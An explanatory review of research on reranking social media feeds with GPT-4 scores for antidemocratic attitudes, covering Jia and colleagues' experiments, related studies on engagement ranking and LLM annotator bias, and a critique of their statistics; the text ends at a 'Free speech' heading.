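# Reranking social media feeds with a language model to reduce partisan animosity

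## Why researchers tried to rank feeds for a social goal

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) used a large language model to score political posts for the antidemocratic attitudes they might encourage, and moved the high-scoring posts toward the bottom of a mock social media feed. US Democrats and Republicans who read that feed reported less hostility toward the other party than those who read a feed ranked by popularity. The difference was small and came from a single sitting of a few minutes.

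Political scientists use the term partisan animosity for dislike of, and hostility toward, supporters of the opposing party. Affective polarization strictly means the gap between warm feelings for one's own party and cold feelings for the other, though many researchers use it for the cold feelings alone. Researchers usually measure these feelings with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warm a person feels toward a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Jia and colleagues asked participants to rate both parties, then reversed the rating of the other party so that higher scores meant more animosity. A rating of 25 degrees, for example, became a score of 75. The average score in their first experiment was 74.67, so the typical participant already felt cold toward the other party before reranking could have much effect.

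Researchers often report differences on such scales using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose the readers of one feed average 77 on animosity and the readers of another average 72. The standard deviation in the first experiment was 22.26, so d = 5 / 22.26, or about 0.22. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the first feed would be more hostile than a randomly chosen reader of the second about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the feed had no effect.

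### What engagement ranking rewards

Large platforms rank posts mainly by engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and other reactions. For each post a user might see, machine learning models estimate the chance of each reaction from that user. The platform then combines the estimates into one number, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight the platform gives it. The highest-scoring post goes to the top. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, a September 2023 commentary by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, including all but one of Jia's team, cites the example of Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions", a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Platforms add other signals, such as satisfaction surveys and predictions that a user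 will click "not interested". But they test changes to the formula mainly against measures such as the number of people who open the app each day.

The worry about ranking posts by engagement is that anger produces reactions too. Early evidence was hard to interpret. Hostile posts did draw more engagement, but people may have seen them because they chose to follow hostile accounts, not because of the ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations with an audit of Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the audit collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together.

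Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more animosity toward the reader's political opponents or allies than tweets from the chronological ranking, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. Users also said the tweets left them feeling worse about the other party, by 0.17, and they rated the political tweets in the engagement ranking as less worth seeing than those in the chronological one. These results are good evidence of what the ranking selected but weaker evidence of its effect on lasting attitudes, because users reported their feelings straight after each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on affective polarization over periods of two weeks to three months.

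*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same platform, by then called X, offers a possible reason for the mismatch between what people react to and what they want. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about their basic values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and societal security, and had a language model label the values in the posts on their feeds. The accounts that people followed tended to express the values they held, with an average correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the posts that X's algorithm favoured from those accounts, the correlation with users' own values was −0.150. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

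Replies may explain part of this. The posts that participants liked or reposted generally fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and among Democrats went slightly against their values, presumably because people reply in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions, but Epstein and colleagues note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. With weights of 27 and 1, a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply and a 10 percent chance of a like scores 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. It ranks above a post with a 40 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.40. If an irritated reader replied to the first post, that reader can expect to see more posts like it, and may reply again.

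Epstein and colleagues say this loop is consistent with their data, but they did not test whether it is causal. They also recorded only 961 personal reactions, from 149 people. They did not measure hostility between parties, and a post that clashes with a reader's values can still be civil. Milli's audit provides more direct evidence on hostility, while Epstein's study supports its underlying premise that a reaction is a poor sign of what a reader values.

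### The eight attitudes

To rank posts for something other than engagement, a platform needs something else to measure, and it has no button that records when a post makes a reader think worse of other people. Jia and colleagues instead drew on political science, taking eight survey variables from a very large experiment and calling them, collectively, antidemocratic attitudes.

| Attitude | What a typical survey item asks |
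|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How warm or cold one feels toward the other party's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Whether one's own party should refuse to accept elections it loses |
| Support for partisan violence | Whether violence by one's own side is justified if the other party wins more races |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Whether one would still vote for a candidate who wanted to reject a lost election |
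| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | How much one wants elected representatives of both parties to work together |
| Social distrust | Whether most people can be trusted |
| Social distance | How comfortable one is with close friends from the other party |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Whether the other party's president was lawfully elected |

The experiment was a megastudy, which tests many treatments at once on the same population with the same outcome measures. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* appeared in *Science* in October 2024 after circulating earlier. A team led by Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu put out an open call for ways to improve Americans' attitudes toward the other party and toward democracy. They received 252 ideas and, with a panel of 29 experts, chose 25, mostly short things to watch, read or do online.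 The team tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans.

Animosity was quite easy to reduce. Of the 25 treatments, 23 lowered it, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points out of 100. American partisans' average animosity on the thermometer rose by 21.9 points between 1978 and 2016, so a 5-point reduction undoes roughly eight years of the rise, at least for the moment. The most effective treatment, a video of British people who bonded despite their political disagreements, lowered animosity by 10.5 points.

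Because participants may have just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, Voelkel and colleagues also gave people 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. The treatments that raised thermometer ratings the most also tended to make people more generous, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two effects. This gives some reassurance that the ratings reflect more than a wish to please the researchers.

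Support for undemocratic practices was harder to reduce. Only six treatments reduced it, and only five reduced support for partisan violence. Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, including three that had lowered animosity. Academics in the field had forecast a correlation of 0.46 between treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on support for undemocratic practices, but the actual correlation was 0.25. For animosity and support for violence, it was about zero. However, willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates did tend to fall along with animosity. Two weeks later, the treatments that had worked at first kept about 32 percent of their effect on animosity and 7 percent of their effect on support for undemocratic practices.

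Voelkel and colleagues separate partisan animosity from antidemocratic attitudes, a label they reserve for support for violence and for breaches of electoral fairness, checks and balances or civil liberties. Jia and colleagues put all eight variables under one heading and sum them. They chose the set because Voelkel's team had tested it on so many people and because it is broad, and they do not claim that it is the only or best one. Still, the megastudy gives reason to expect that a feed ranked by the sum would shift animosity well before it shifted support for undemocratic practices.

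### Scoring posts for the goal itself

Platforms and researchers already had remedies for divisive feeds. One was to balance posts from liberal and conservative sources, but this considers only who is speaking, so a balanced feed can still be full of insults from both sides. Another was content moderation, which considers the post itself. Bernstein and colleagues observe that moderation concentrates on violations serious enough to remove. Much of the contempt people express for the other party breaks no rule. Jia and colleagues call such remedies indirect because they may reduce animosity but are not optimized to do so.

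To simulate a platform that asks readers what they want to see, Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by the user's stated preferences. The new feed contained less hostility than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the other party were not significantly better than under the engagement ranking. People apparently prefer not to read insults aimed at their own side, and that preference is not much help to a platform trying to reduce animosity between the parties.

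The proposal of Jia and colleagues was to make the social goal part of the ranking. An objective function is the quantity that engineers set a system to maximize or minimize, and a societal objective function, in their coinage, is one that they build from an established social science measure. Bernstein and colleagues give the recipe in four steps. Researchers pick a measure of the thing they care about, turn it into an automated model that scores posts, check the model's scores against careful human ones, and put the model into the ranking algorithm. In a feed that already runs on a weighted sum, the last step could be as simple as one more term:

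new score = engagement score − λ × societal score

The societal score is higher for more harmful posts, and λ sets how much engagement the platform will give up to avoid them.

Scoring posts for a social goal used to be the obstacle because there was too little training data. Platforms can train models on billions of likes, but survey answers are scarce, and nobody has a billion posts reliably labeled for support for partisan violence. However, social scientists have spent decades writing definitions and rating instructions precise enough for two strangers to apply them and agree. A large language model can use these instructions directly, with no training examples.

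Bernstein and colleagues raise several of the obvious objections themselves. Someone has to choose the values. Any score will differ somewhat from the value it stands for, and a ranking system can exploit the difference. Values can also conflict. When Facebook began to favour conversation between friends, it spread more misinformation. They reply that feeds already embed values, chiefly the individual user's enjoyment and sense of control, and that people can argue about a value more easily once it is explicit. That seems right, and it rebuts the idea that an engagement ranking is neutral, but it does not settle who should set λ. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version of the commentary for general readers, mentions user controls and public participation as possibilities, but concedes that very few users ever change a default.

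Researchers also needed to find out whether this would work. Moving high-scoring posts down might have no effect on readers, or a language model might be unable to tell which posts deserve a high score. Jia and colleagues tested these two risks separately. In Study 1, members of the team scored the posts by hand, and 1,380 American partisans took part in an experiment on feeds that used those scores. Study 2 compared the human scores with those of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Study 3 repeated the experiment with 558 participants, using GPT-4's scores instead of the human ones. Both experiments used a mock feed of real Facebook posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later ran a trial on a live platform, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in which they reranked people's own feeds on X for ten days.

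## How a post is scored

Jia and colleagues began with 10,000 political posts published on public Facebook pages between January 1 and February 1, 2023. They used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for monitoring public posts, to find the posts with the most interactions on the pages of politicians, parties, government bodies and similar groups. They then grouped the posts by engagement and sampled across the groups, which left 405 posts with 24 to 92,520 interactions each.

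Two members of the team rated all 405 posts on the eight variables from the megastudy. A rating of 1 meant that the attitude was absent from the post, 2 that it was somewhat present, and 3 that it was strongly present. The post's antidemocratic score is the sum of the eight ratings and ranges from 8 to 24.

### From people to posts

Voelkel and colleagues had measured these attitudes by asking people about themselves. A Facebook post has no attitudes, so Jia and colleagues rated how strongly each post would promote the attitude in its readers. This is hard to predict, because the same insult might turn one reader against the other party and make another embarrassed by their own.

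The team made the task manageable by listing features a rater could look for in the text. For partisan animosity, the features are partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post with neither gets 1, a post with one gets 2, and a post with both gets 3. Some features, including emotion or exaggeration, came from the team's own work on the rules and not from the survey literature. The rules largely replace questions about readers with questions about wording. For social distrust, the survey's question about trusting most people became a search for name-calling, other terms that reduce trust, and emotion.

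For GPT-4, the team turned the rules into eight prompts, one for each variable. Each prompt defines the variable, lists the features, explains how to turn them into a rating, and asks for the rating followed by a reason. The team used gpt-4-0314 at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, so at this setting the same post could get different ratings on different runs. The team refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for testing.

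### A worked example

A hypothetical post calls the other party's members of Congress crooks and clowns who are destroying the country. It contains partisan name-calling and heated language, but it doesn't endorse anything undemocratic or discuss a particular issue. The ratings below are calculated from the published prompts, not produced by GPT-4.

| Variable | Features listed in the prompt | Rating |
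|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 1 or 2 |
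| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Social distrust | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Social distance | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities | 1 to 3 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | One-sided facts or a stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration | 2 |
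| **Total** | | **17 to 20** |

The total is a range because two of the prompts have gaps. On undemocratic candidates, a post gets 1 if it has no support for such a candidate, no name-calling and no emotion, 2 if it has only the support, and 3 if it has all three. The example has name-calling and emotion but no such support, so no rule covers it. The social distance prompt has a similar gap for a post with two of its three features. A rater who gives 1 whenever no rule fits will reach 17, and the harshest reading gives 20. If the post also took a side on an issue such as gun control, the last rating would rise to 3 and the range would become 18 to 21.

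All eight prompts list emotion or exaggeration as a feature, and in six of them it alone is enough to raise a rating from 1 to 2. A post with heated language and no other listed feature therefore scores at least 14. The prompts for opposition to bipartisan cooperation and for social distrust list identical features and differ only in the name and definition of the variable. The prompt for partisan animosity is nearly the same, so one insult counts toward three ratings.

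A post might propose, in measured language, to close polling stations in areas where the other party is strong. The prompt on undemocratic practices has no rule for scoring support expressed without name-calling or emotion. If GPT-4 relied on the definition instead and gave the post a 3, with a 2 for taking a stance on a controversial issue and a 1 for everything else, the post would score 11, far below the one about crooks and clowns.

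The score mostly measures hostile tone. This may not matter much for a feed meant to reduce partisan animosity, since insults are a plausible cause of dislike, but it makes the score a poor detector of calm attacks on democratic rules.

### How closely GPT-4 matched the human raters

The two human raters agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was .895 for their total scores. On single variables it ranged from .697 for partisan violence to .889 for partisan animosity. But these two raters had also written the codebook, so their agreement shows that they could apply it consistently. It doesn't show that an ordinary Democrat and an ordinary Republican would.

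In Study 2, Jia and colleagues compared GPT-4's total scores with the human ones on the 200 posts they had set aside. Alpha was .78. Spearman's rho, which compares the order of two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was .75. Order matters most in a feed, and this is a good result for a model working only from written instructions. GPT-4's scores were off by 1.2 points on average and tended to be slightly low. That error is larger than it seems on a scale from 8 to 24, because most posts scored near the bottom. The human raters gave a 1 in 79.2 percent of their ratings, so the average post's total was between 9.7 and 11.3.

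GPT-4 did less well on the separate ratings. It matched the human rating 81.5 percent of the time, but a program that always answered 1 would have matched it 79.2 percent of the time. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses, is a fairer test, and it averaged .58. Agreement was highest on partisan animosity (alpha of .81) and partisan violence (.73). On support for undemocratic practices, agreement was slightly worse than chance (−.093).

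Jia and colleagues attribute that failure to rarity. The human raters gave 99 percent of the test posts a 1 on this variable, and the same was true of support for undemocratic candidates, so GPT-4 had almost no examples to detect. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4 matched the humans on only 72.5 percent of posts for undemocratic practices, so it must have rated about a quarter of the posts above 1. Under the prompt, any post with name-calling or emotion gets a 2, even if it supports nothing undemocratic. GPT-4 seems to have followed this rule when the human raters did not. If so, the raters would have given the crooks-and-clowns post a 1 for undemocratic practices.

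These disagreements had little effect on the overall ranking, because the order of the human totals depended almost entirely on the other six variables. With the same prompts, GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, did about as well on the total, with a rho of .76, an alpha of .76 and an average error of 1.1 points. It was much worse than GPT-4 on partisan violence (an alpha of .36) and better on politicized facts (.74 against .51). The two models could reach the same overall agreement despite these differences if the total depends mainly on hostile tone, which both could recognize.

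### Justified anger

Every prompt includes emotion, so the score will also push down posts by people who are right to be angry. Suppose that after a school shooting, a parent writes a furious post saying that politicians of both parties have failed, but calls nobody names. The post would still score at least 14, three points more than the calm proposal to close polling stations. The prompt on social distance also lists mass shootings among the events that count toward a higher rating.

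Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that anger may be appropriate in the face of injustice and that protest and debate are a critical part of politics. They argue that a ranking should balance several values instead of pursuing one. This is sensible, but the feed they tested pursued only one, so the balancing remains a proposal. A platform that adopted it would need a second score to lift the parent's post and would have to decide how much weight to give that score.

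A smaller fix would be to count emotion only when it comes with name-calling or support for something undemocratic. The parent's post would then fall to around 8 or 9, while the crooks-and-clowns post would keep its high score. Only a test could show whether a feed ranked this way would reduce animosity as much. Piccardi and colleagues changed a different part of the method in their later trial on X, replacing the sum with a threshold of four out of eight attitudes and factors.

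### Political bias in the rater

A language model might also rate the same words differently depending on which side they come from. Jia and colleagues warn that models carry biases, and that a model that understands one community's language poorly may misjudge its posts. Study 2 did not break down GPT-4's errors by the party that a post supported or attacked, so it cannot show whether the scores favored one party. Jia and colleagues also point out that people could write posts to manipulate the model's ratings.

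Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested for this kind of bias directly. They had four models from OpenAI and Meta label 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each model labeled every statement five times, once with no party named and once under the name of each of four parties. The models were 17.2 percentage points more likely to label a statement negative when it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party, and 13.9 points more likely to label it positive when it carried the Greens' name.

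Human coders in an earlier experiment showed the same bias to a lesser degree. In a like-for-like comparison, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by about 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for the humans. The humans reacted only to the parties at the two extremes, while the models also reacted to the center-left and center-right parties.

A party's name can be fair evidence of what an ambiguous sentence about immigration means. It is much weaker evidence of whether a sentence is an insult, so the finding may not fully apply to the antidemocratic score. A platform could still use the same method to test that score by swapping "Democrats" and "Republicans" in a few hundred posts, scoring both versions, and checking whether the totals change.

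The evidence from other studies is mixed. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans when labeling comments on LGBTQ+ news. Models trained on such labels may lean toward the first two groups. But *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), which compared three models with human raters on four tasks, found that a model's agreement with a rater depended mainly on how much people disagreed about the text, and much less on the rater's demographic group. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) had models identify the stance of political statements. Accuracy differed more between datasets than between models, and it fell when the target of a statement was unclear. Sarcasm or a vague "they" could well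 reduce accuracy in a feed too.

Instructions can also bias a model's judgments. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models a left-wing or right-wing persona and asked them to detect hate speech. Two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their assigned side. In one of them, right-wing personas flagged 75.9 percent of the content aimed at right-wingers, compared with 63.1 percent for left-wing personas. These results show that whoever writes the prompt can influence how readily a model flags attacks on each side, but not that Jia and colleagues' scores leaned either way, since they assigned no persona.

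Checking one model against another might not expose a bias, because both models may share it. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models with different political leanings as judges, and they agreed closely. All three placed a balanced answer somewhat to the left, at an average of 15.5 on a scale where a clearly left-wing answer scored 50.1 and a clearly right-wing one −62.3. This was only one answer, and it may have leaned slightly left. Still, human raters from both parties would be a better check than another model.

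### Who chooses the values

Even a perfectly fair rater would apply values that someone else chose. Jia and colleagues say their method does not determine which values to encode or who should decide, and that bad actors could use it to spread harmful content. Like Bernstein and colleagues, they respond that feeds already embed values. In Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), Michelle Lam, who led the study with Jia, says researchers should also test other values and the trade-offs between them, especially in communities with different norms.

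In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) let users choose the values used to rank their feeds. They note that earlier work, including Jia's, ranked feeds by single values that researchers or platforms had selected without input from users. Bernstein worked on both projects, so this is partly self-criticism. The team gathered 145 values from six existing lists, dropped those that a rater could not judge from a single post, and merged those that overlapped. This left 78 values, including wisdom, humor, tolerance and equality.

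Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders a user's feed on X. The user gives each chosen value a weight, positive to see more of it and negative to see less. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 2. The extension multiplies each rating by the user's weight and adds the results, much as an engagement ranking does with predicted reactions. If a user sets wisdom to 0.5 and spam to −1, a post rated 2 for wisdom and 1 for spam scores (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 0. Reordering takes five to ten seconds. To check the ratings, the team had five people label 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model was right about whether a value was present 81.2 percent of the time. Its average error was 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for a single human measured against the other four.

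Of 12 people who tried both a single list of values and the full library, 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment with 257 participants, those with the full library gave high average weights to cheerfulness (0.47) and usefulness (0.38), on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.13 to tolerance and 0.07 to equality. So if users set the weights, the values closest to reducing partisan animosity may have little influence on the feed. Milli and colleagues found the same limit when they reordered tweets by users' stated preferences. Partisan hostility harms people other than the reader, and a reader who enjoys it has no particular reason to reduce it.

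*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) goes further by dropping the fixed list. It lets users of Bluesky, which allows custom feeds, describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into sources and criteria, which the user can edit, and scores posts against the criteria. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count. In a study lasting several weeks, the 15 participants found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled. Their feedback suggested combining user-chosen and engagement-based ranking. Since few users ever change a default, a platform would still have to choose the values in it.

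## What the reranked feeds did in the experiments

For Study 1, Jia and colleagues put their mock feed on a site called PolitiFeed. In March 2023 they recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, an online pool of survey participants. They turned away anyone who leaned toward neither party, then removed inattentive and duplicate participants, which left 1,380 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. Six groups read 60 political posts, which took about seven minutes on average, and then filled in a questionnaire. The seventh group filled in the questionnaire without reading the posts.

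| Group | What participants saw | People | Animosity compared with the engagement feed | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Posts with the most interactions first | 207 | – | – | – |
| Downranking | Posts with the highest antidemocratic scores last | 191 | −4.97 | 0.25 | .02 |
| Remove-and-replace | Engagement order, with pro-democratic posts in place of antidemocratic ones | 193 | −4.48 | 0.20 | .04 |
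| Content warning | Engagement order, with a blur and a warning over antidemocratic posts | 192 | −3.21 | 0.18 | .10 |
| Ideologically balanced | Liberal and conservative sources in alternation | 197 | −0.95 | 0.06 | .65 |
| Chronological | Newest posts first | 198 | −4.82 | 0.23 | .02 |
| No feed | Nothing | 202 | −8.07 | 0.40 | <.001 |

The differences are in points on the 0-to-100 animosity scale, adjusted for party. The d values are consistent with the unadjusted averages, which were slightly further apart for downranking (73.25 versus 78.68). Compared with members of their own party who read the engagement feed, Democrats who read the downranking feed averaged 5.3 points less animosity, and Republicans averaged 4.4 points less.

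The team measured animosity only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show that any one person's feelings changed. It compares groups that were similar at the start because people were assigned to them at random.

### Different posts or a different order

The team scored 405 posts but showed each person only 60, so what people saw depended on how the team picked those 60. If they sorted all 405 by antidemocratic score and took the 60 lowest, people with the downranking feed saw almost no hostile posts. If they picked 60 posts first and then sorted them, everyone saw the same posts, and the downranking feed only moved the hostile ones toward the end.

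Downranking most likely changed only the order of the posts, not which posts were in the feed, though Jia and colleagues do not say so outright. They write that the feeds had "the same inventory content but different ranking methods", but they also use "inventory" for the full set of 405 posts. Other accounts suggest that the feed's posts were fixed. Stanford HAI describes a single 60-post feed shown under different conditions. In *Building a Better Social Media Feed*, a post on the recruiting company's blog, Jia and Lam distinguish the feed that removed antidemocratic posts from the one that placed them toward the bottom. Piccardi and colleagues, a team that includes Jia and Bernstein, later described the experiment as a test "on a fixed feed".

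If so, the effect is a little surprising, because the hostile posts came last, just before the questions about the other party, when they should have been freshest in people's minds. Participants spent about seven seconds per post on average, so many may have skimmed the end. The first few posts may also have set the mood for the rest. The team recorded the time each person spent on the whole feed, not on each post, so both explanations remain open.

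### Harm avoided or benefit added

People who read no feed had the least animosity, averaging 8.07 points below those who read the engagement feed. Their average is the best available estimate of how everyone felt on arrival. People who read the downranking feed averaged 4.97 points below the engagement group, about three fifths of that gap (4.97 / 8.07 = 0.62). Nothing in the results suggests that people left the downranking feed feeling warmer toward the other party than when they arrived, and they may have left slightly colder. Their animosity was about 3 points higher than in the no-feed group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .19).

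This is stronger evidence that the engagement feed was harmful than that the downranking feed was beneficial. It doesn't show what caused the harm. Every post on PolitiFeed was political, and no group read nonpolitical posts for comparison, so some of the 8 points may come from reading about politics for seven minutes, whatever the tone.

The chronological feed is a bigger problem for the method because it did about as well as downranking without any scoring of posts. Its readers had 4.82 points less animosity than readers of the engagement feed. Jia and colleagues had predicted that their three feeds would beat both the engagement feed and the chronological feed. None beat the chronological feed, so their description of the prediction as "mostly supported" is generous.

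They do discuss the result among their limitations. They conclude that engagement ranking may be the main danger, and that platforms willing to give up algorithmic ranking could consider chronological order. For platforms that want to keep control over what users see first, they offer the antidemocratic score as a way to do so with less harm. That is a fair argument, but it makes the score a substitute for a simpler remedy that worked as well in this experiment. (Guess and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave real Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed.)

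The comparison between downranking and chronological order is also imprecise. The measured difference was 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so one feed could be noticeably better than the other without the experiment detecting it.

Still, the tie is hard to explain if hostile posts do less damage the later they appear. A post's date has no obvious connection to its hostility, so chronological order should scatter hostile posts throughout the feed, and putting them all at the end should have worked better. Perhaps the damage came from opening with the most popular posts, and any order that broke up that opening would have helped about as much. A future experiment could test this by including a feed in random order.

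The ideologically balanced feed had almost no effect. Its readers averaged less than a point below readers of the engagement feed. This fits the earlier objection that balancing sources doesn't account for what they say, although the difference between the balanced and downranking feeds was not statistically significant (p = .08).

### How much weight Study 1 can bear

Comparing every pair of the seven groups takes 21 tests. At the usual threshold of p < .05, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive when there is no real difference, so 21 tests would produce about one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Jia and colleagues say they used it, but the p-values they printed for Study 1 appear to be uncorrected.

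Anyone can check this from the published table, which gives a standard error for each difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it. For downranking, the difference was 4.97 and the standard error 2.11, a ratio of 2.36. In a single uncorrected test, that ratio gives a p-value of about .02, the value in the table. Multiplying the unrounded p-value by 21 would give about .39. For remove-and-replace, the table's p-value is .04, and the same multiplication would give about .7.

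Only two of the 21 comparisons would remain significant after the correction, and both involve the no-feed group, which had less animosity than the engagement group (corrected p of about .003) and the balanced group (about .04). The overall test for any difference among the seven groups was significant at p = .01, but the no-feed group could account for much of that result.

Correcting for all 21 pairs is harsh, because most of them were not among the main predictions the team registered in advance. The predictions about animosity cover six comparisons, three feeds against two controls. With a correction for those six, the p-value for downranking is about .11. With a correction for only the three comparisons with the engagement feed, it is just over .05. Downranking misses the usual .05 threshold under all three corrections.

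Study 1's failure to reach statistical significance is weak evidence that downranking had no effect. The team chose the sample size to detect an overall difference among the groups, and each group had only about 200 people. If the true effect of downranking were d = 0.2, a comparison between two groups of that size would reach p < .05 only about half the time, even without a correction. Study 1 alone therefore gives a plausible estimate of the effect but little assurance that the effect is real.

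### The repeat with GPT-4's scores

Study 3 provided some of that assurance. In June 2023, Jia and colleagues recruited 558 new participants from the same pool and showed each of them one of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one downranked posts using the human scores, and one downranked them using GPT-4's scores. The researchers otherwise followed the same procedure and again registered their prediction in advance.

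Average animosity was 74.82 for the engagement feed, 68.96 for the human-scored feed (d = 0.27) and 69.32 for the GPT-4 feed (d = 0.25). The team reports that both reductions were significant after correction, and these figures are consistent with a correction for three comparisons. The GPT-4 result is only narrowly significant. With about 186 people per group, a d of 0.25 has an uncorrected p-value of about .016, and multiplying that by three gives a value close to .05.

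The agreement between the two experiments is more persuasive than either p-value. Human-scored downranking lowered animosity by about 5 points in March and about 6 in June, with different people. A rough pooling gives 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 8, which chance alone would rarely produce. On this site and with these posts, people who read the downranking feed probably ended up somewhat less hostile than people who read the engagement feed.

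The two downranking feeds in Study 3 differed by only 0.36 points, so GPT-4's scoring errors made no visible difference to readers. Jia and Lam write that the GPT-4 feed was "just as effective" as the human-scored one. That may be true, but the groups were so small that the data are also compatible with a gap of 4 points in either direction.

Study 3 replicated the finding that downranking beats engagement ranking. It had no chronological feed and no group without a feed, so it couldn't retest the findings that make this result hard to interpret. Study 1 is still the only evidence on whether downranking does anything that chronological order doesn't.

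Animosity was also lower in every group in June than in March. The engagement group averaged 3.9 points less than the March engagement group, a drop nearly as large as the effect of reranking. The posts were from January, so they were about five months old by June. Jia and colleagues recommend that future experiments use timely posts, since old news may provoke people less.

### Whose attitudes moved, and which

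In an unplanned analysis of Study 1, Jia and colleagues separated weak partisans from strong ones. Compared with the engagement feed, remove-and-replace had an effect of d = 0.42 among weak partisans (p = .01) and 0.14 among strong partisans (p = .51). For downranking, the effects were 0.29 (p = .04) and 0.22 (p = .24). They conclude that reranking worked mainly on weak partisans, whose attitudes are presumably easier to shift.

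The remove-and-replace results suggest that the effect differed between weak and strong partisans, but the downranking results hardly do. The two downranking effects, 0.29 and 0.22, are very close, and it is little evidence of a difference that one passed the .05 threshold and the other didn't. In a general test, the strength of people's partisanship altered the effects of the feeds (p = .03), but that test covered all the feeds at once. The downranking data are compatible with equal effects on weak and strong partisans.

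None of the feeds had a significant effect on support for undemocratic practices (p = .47 for any difference among the seven groups). The team asked participants whether their own party should close polling stations in areas that favor the other side, ignore unfavorable court rulings, prosecute journalists who accuse its politicians without revealing their sources, or refuse to accept elections it loses. Average support was 15.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with Republicans at 20.5 and Democrats at 12.7.

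Jia and colleagues note that the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues had the same difficulty. One likely reason is that most participants already rejected these practices, which left little room for improvement. Another is that the posts almost never contained support for them, so reordering the posts could hardly reduce people's exposure to it. A feed with more open calls to reject an election might produce a different result, but nobody could predict that result from this one.

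### What readers thought of the feeds

Jia and colleagues say that downranking and remove-and-replace reduced animosity without compromising participants' experience or engagement. The evidence on satisfaction is fairly good. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the feed was worth their time, satisfied them, and helped users find relevant items.

| Average satisfaction, Study 1 | Democrats | Republicans |
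|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 4.53 | 4.52 |
| Downranking | 5.04 | 4.43 |
| Remove-and-replace | 5.20 | 5.20 |

Democrats preferred the downranking feed to the engagement feed (p = .04), while Republicans rated the two about the same (p = .79). Both parties liked the remove-and-replace feed best of the three. These p-values also look uncorrected, so the evidence for the improvements is tentative, but there is no sign that either reranked feed annoyed people.

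However, the engagement feed was a weak baseline. It ranked posts by total interactions, counting a like, a share and an angry reaction equally, and showed everyone the same order. A reranked feed that satisfies people as well as this one might still satisfy them less than a real platform's personalized feed.

#### Free speech

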